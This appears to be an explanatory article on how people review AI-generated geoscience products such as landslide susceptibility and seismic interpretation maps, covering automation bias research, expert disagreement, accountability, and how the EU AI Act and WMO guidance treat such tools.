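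A geologist checking a landslide map has the relevant knowledge and a reason to care, which should help her catch errors. But the map is hard to verify, because she may have to walk to the slope. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and explanations of the output don't reliably reduce this deference. Sometimes they increase trust in a wrong answer.

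One possible remedy is to hide the predictions the model is least sure of. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on decisions about treating acute respiratory failure. Clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with inaccurate AI predictions. Hiding the uncertain predictions raised this to 55%, but clinicians left more of the patients who needed treatment untreated. A landslide map with greyed-out areas could have the same side effect if planners read "no prediction" as "no danger". The legend should mark those areas as needing investigation.

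Review can also fail because people ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Language models have improved a lot since then, so a reviewer who overrules one on a written case may now be even more likely to make the answer worse. However, written cases suit a model well because someone has already collected and described the evidence.

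These results suggest giving reviewers a narrower job than approving a whole map. A district could add some known errors to the map and count how many the reviewers find. If they find only four of ten, they have probably missed real errors too. The district could also direct reviewers to places where they have information that the model lacks, such as slopes with old landslides under forest.

### Responsibility and accuracy

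In an open letter from November 2026, 36 geoscientists call for human oversight of AI-assisted research and for authors to be accountable for their claims, whether or not AI helped produce them. They worry most that researchers will put their names to results they could not explain or defend, and that others will then build on those results.

Zaccagnino and colleagues want journals to ask how authors used AI and how they checked its output. They also want universities to give reviewers time for their work and to examine students orally, including on tasks done without AI. They share the worry that automating routine work could leave young researchers with too little practice, but acknowledge that it could also free up time for mentoring and harder work.

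Experts can be unreliable too. Their landslide maps of the same Italian basin mostly did not match, and most of the geoscientists shown Bond and colleagues' seismic image misread it. According to AAPG Explorer, only 10% of the seismic interpretations correctly showed how old faults had later moved in reverse, a process called inversion. An automated model at least gives the same answer each time it runs on the same data, so people can measure its errors and correct them.

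However, the letter's central claim still holds despite this objection, because it is about responsibility rather than accuracy. Zaccagnino and colleagues accept that an author cannot guarantee that every conclusion is right. But a named author has a reason to check the work, and the people it affects have somebody to question. Both would matter even if the model were more accurate than the author. A signature alone does not improve the work, though, because a tired reviewer can still sign a bad map.

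A model can be consistent and still be wrong, since it repeats the mistakes in its labels. Independent experts make different mistakes, which can be exposed by comparing their answers. If three geologists each independently catch 45.5% of a map's errors, together they catch about 84%. In practice, they would catch fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone to see and all three might defer to the same model. They should therefore form their own views before they see the model's output or talk to each other.

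Seismic interpreters already have procedures for handling disagreement. *Increasing the quality of seismic interpretation* (Macrae et al., 2016) describes a proposal for interpreters to produce several models of the same image and test each one against accepted geological rules. Experts can then judge how likely each model that passes is. Software could produce many of the alternatives and apply the rules that people can state precisely.

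*An AI-assisted conditioning and geological interpretation workflow* (2026) presents a workflow for seismic data from the Netherlands that needs human labels for only a small share of the faults and finds the rest automatically. This makes interpretation faster and more consistent, but the paper still calls human correction essential for keeping the results geologically plausible and adapting them to local conditions.

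### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An amendment delaying these rules came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028.

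*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendment changed the dates but not the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. Technical standards are also late. A system that meets an official standard counts as complying with the corresponding rules, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

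Most scientific hazard maps would probably fall outside the high-risk category. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm, so tools that only inform or support people do not count. The operator must also be an organisation that its government has formally designated as critical.

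Some of the examples are close to geoscience. A system that uses live water levels to control locks during a flood is high-risk, and so is one that predicts sewer overflows that could affect drinking water. But the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes a system that warns a power grid's control centre of likely outages, because a person decides what to do and the warning is only one of several safeguards.

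By the same reasoning, a susceptibility map that planners consult would probably be exempt, even if it led to a building ban. A system that detects a moving slope and closes the road below would probably be high-risk if a designated road authority ran it. The legal classification therefore depends on how directly the software acts, although a wrong map can do just as much harm when people act on it slowly.

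The boundary is still unclear. The draft counts a system as a safety component if it detects maintenance needs that would directly cause physical harm if ignored, but it lists predictive maintenance for roads as exempt. The difference seems to be whether other safeguards would catch the problem. The European Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may change.

Official guidance on weather and flood warnings calls for more human involvement than the Act does for advisory tools. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water, considers rigorous verification essential before forecasters use AI products routinely. Its *Artificial intelligence* page makes human experts responsible for evaluating the output, interpreting its uncertainty and considering who is vulnerable locally. WMO (2025) also called for AI to complement established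 forecasting methods rather than replace them, and for national weather services to remain the single official voice.

In a pilot project in Malawi, forecasters produce AI forecasts themselves and compare them with the existing ones before deciding how useful the AI forecasts are for warnings. A geological survey could introduce an automated landslide map in the same way, comparing it with the current map over a few rainy seasons. The new map should also go through the usual peer review, as the US Geological Survey's AI-assisted mineral assessments do.
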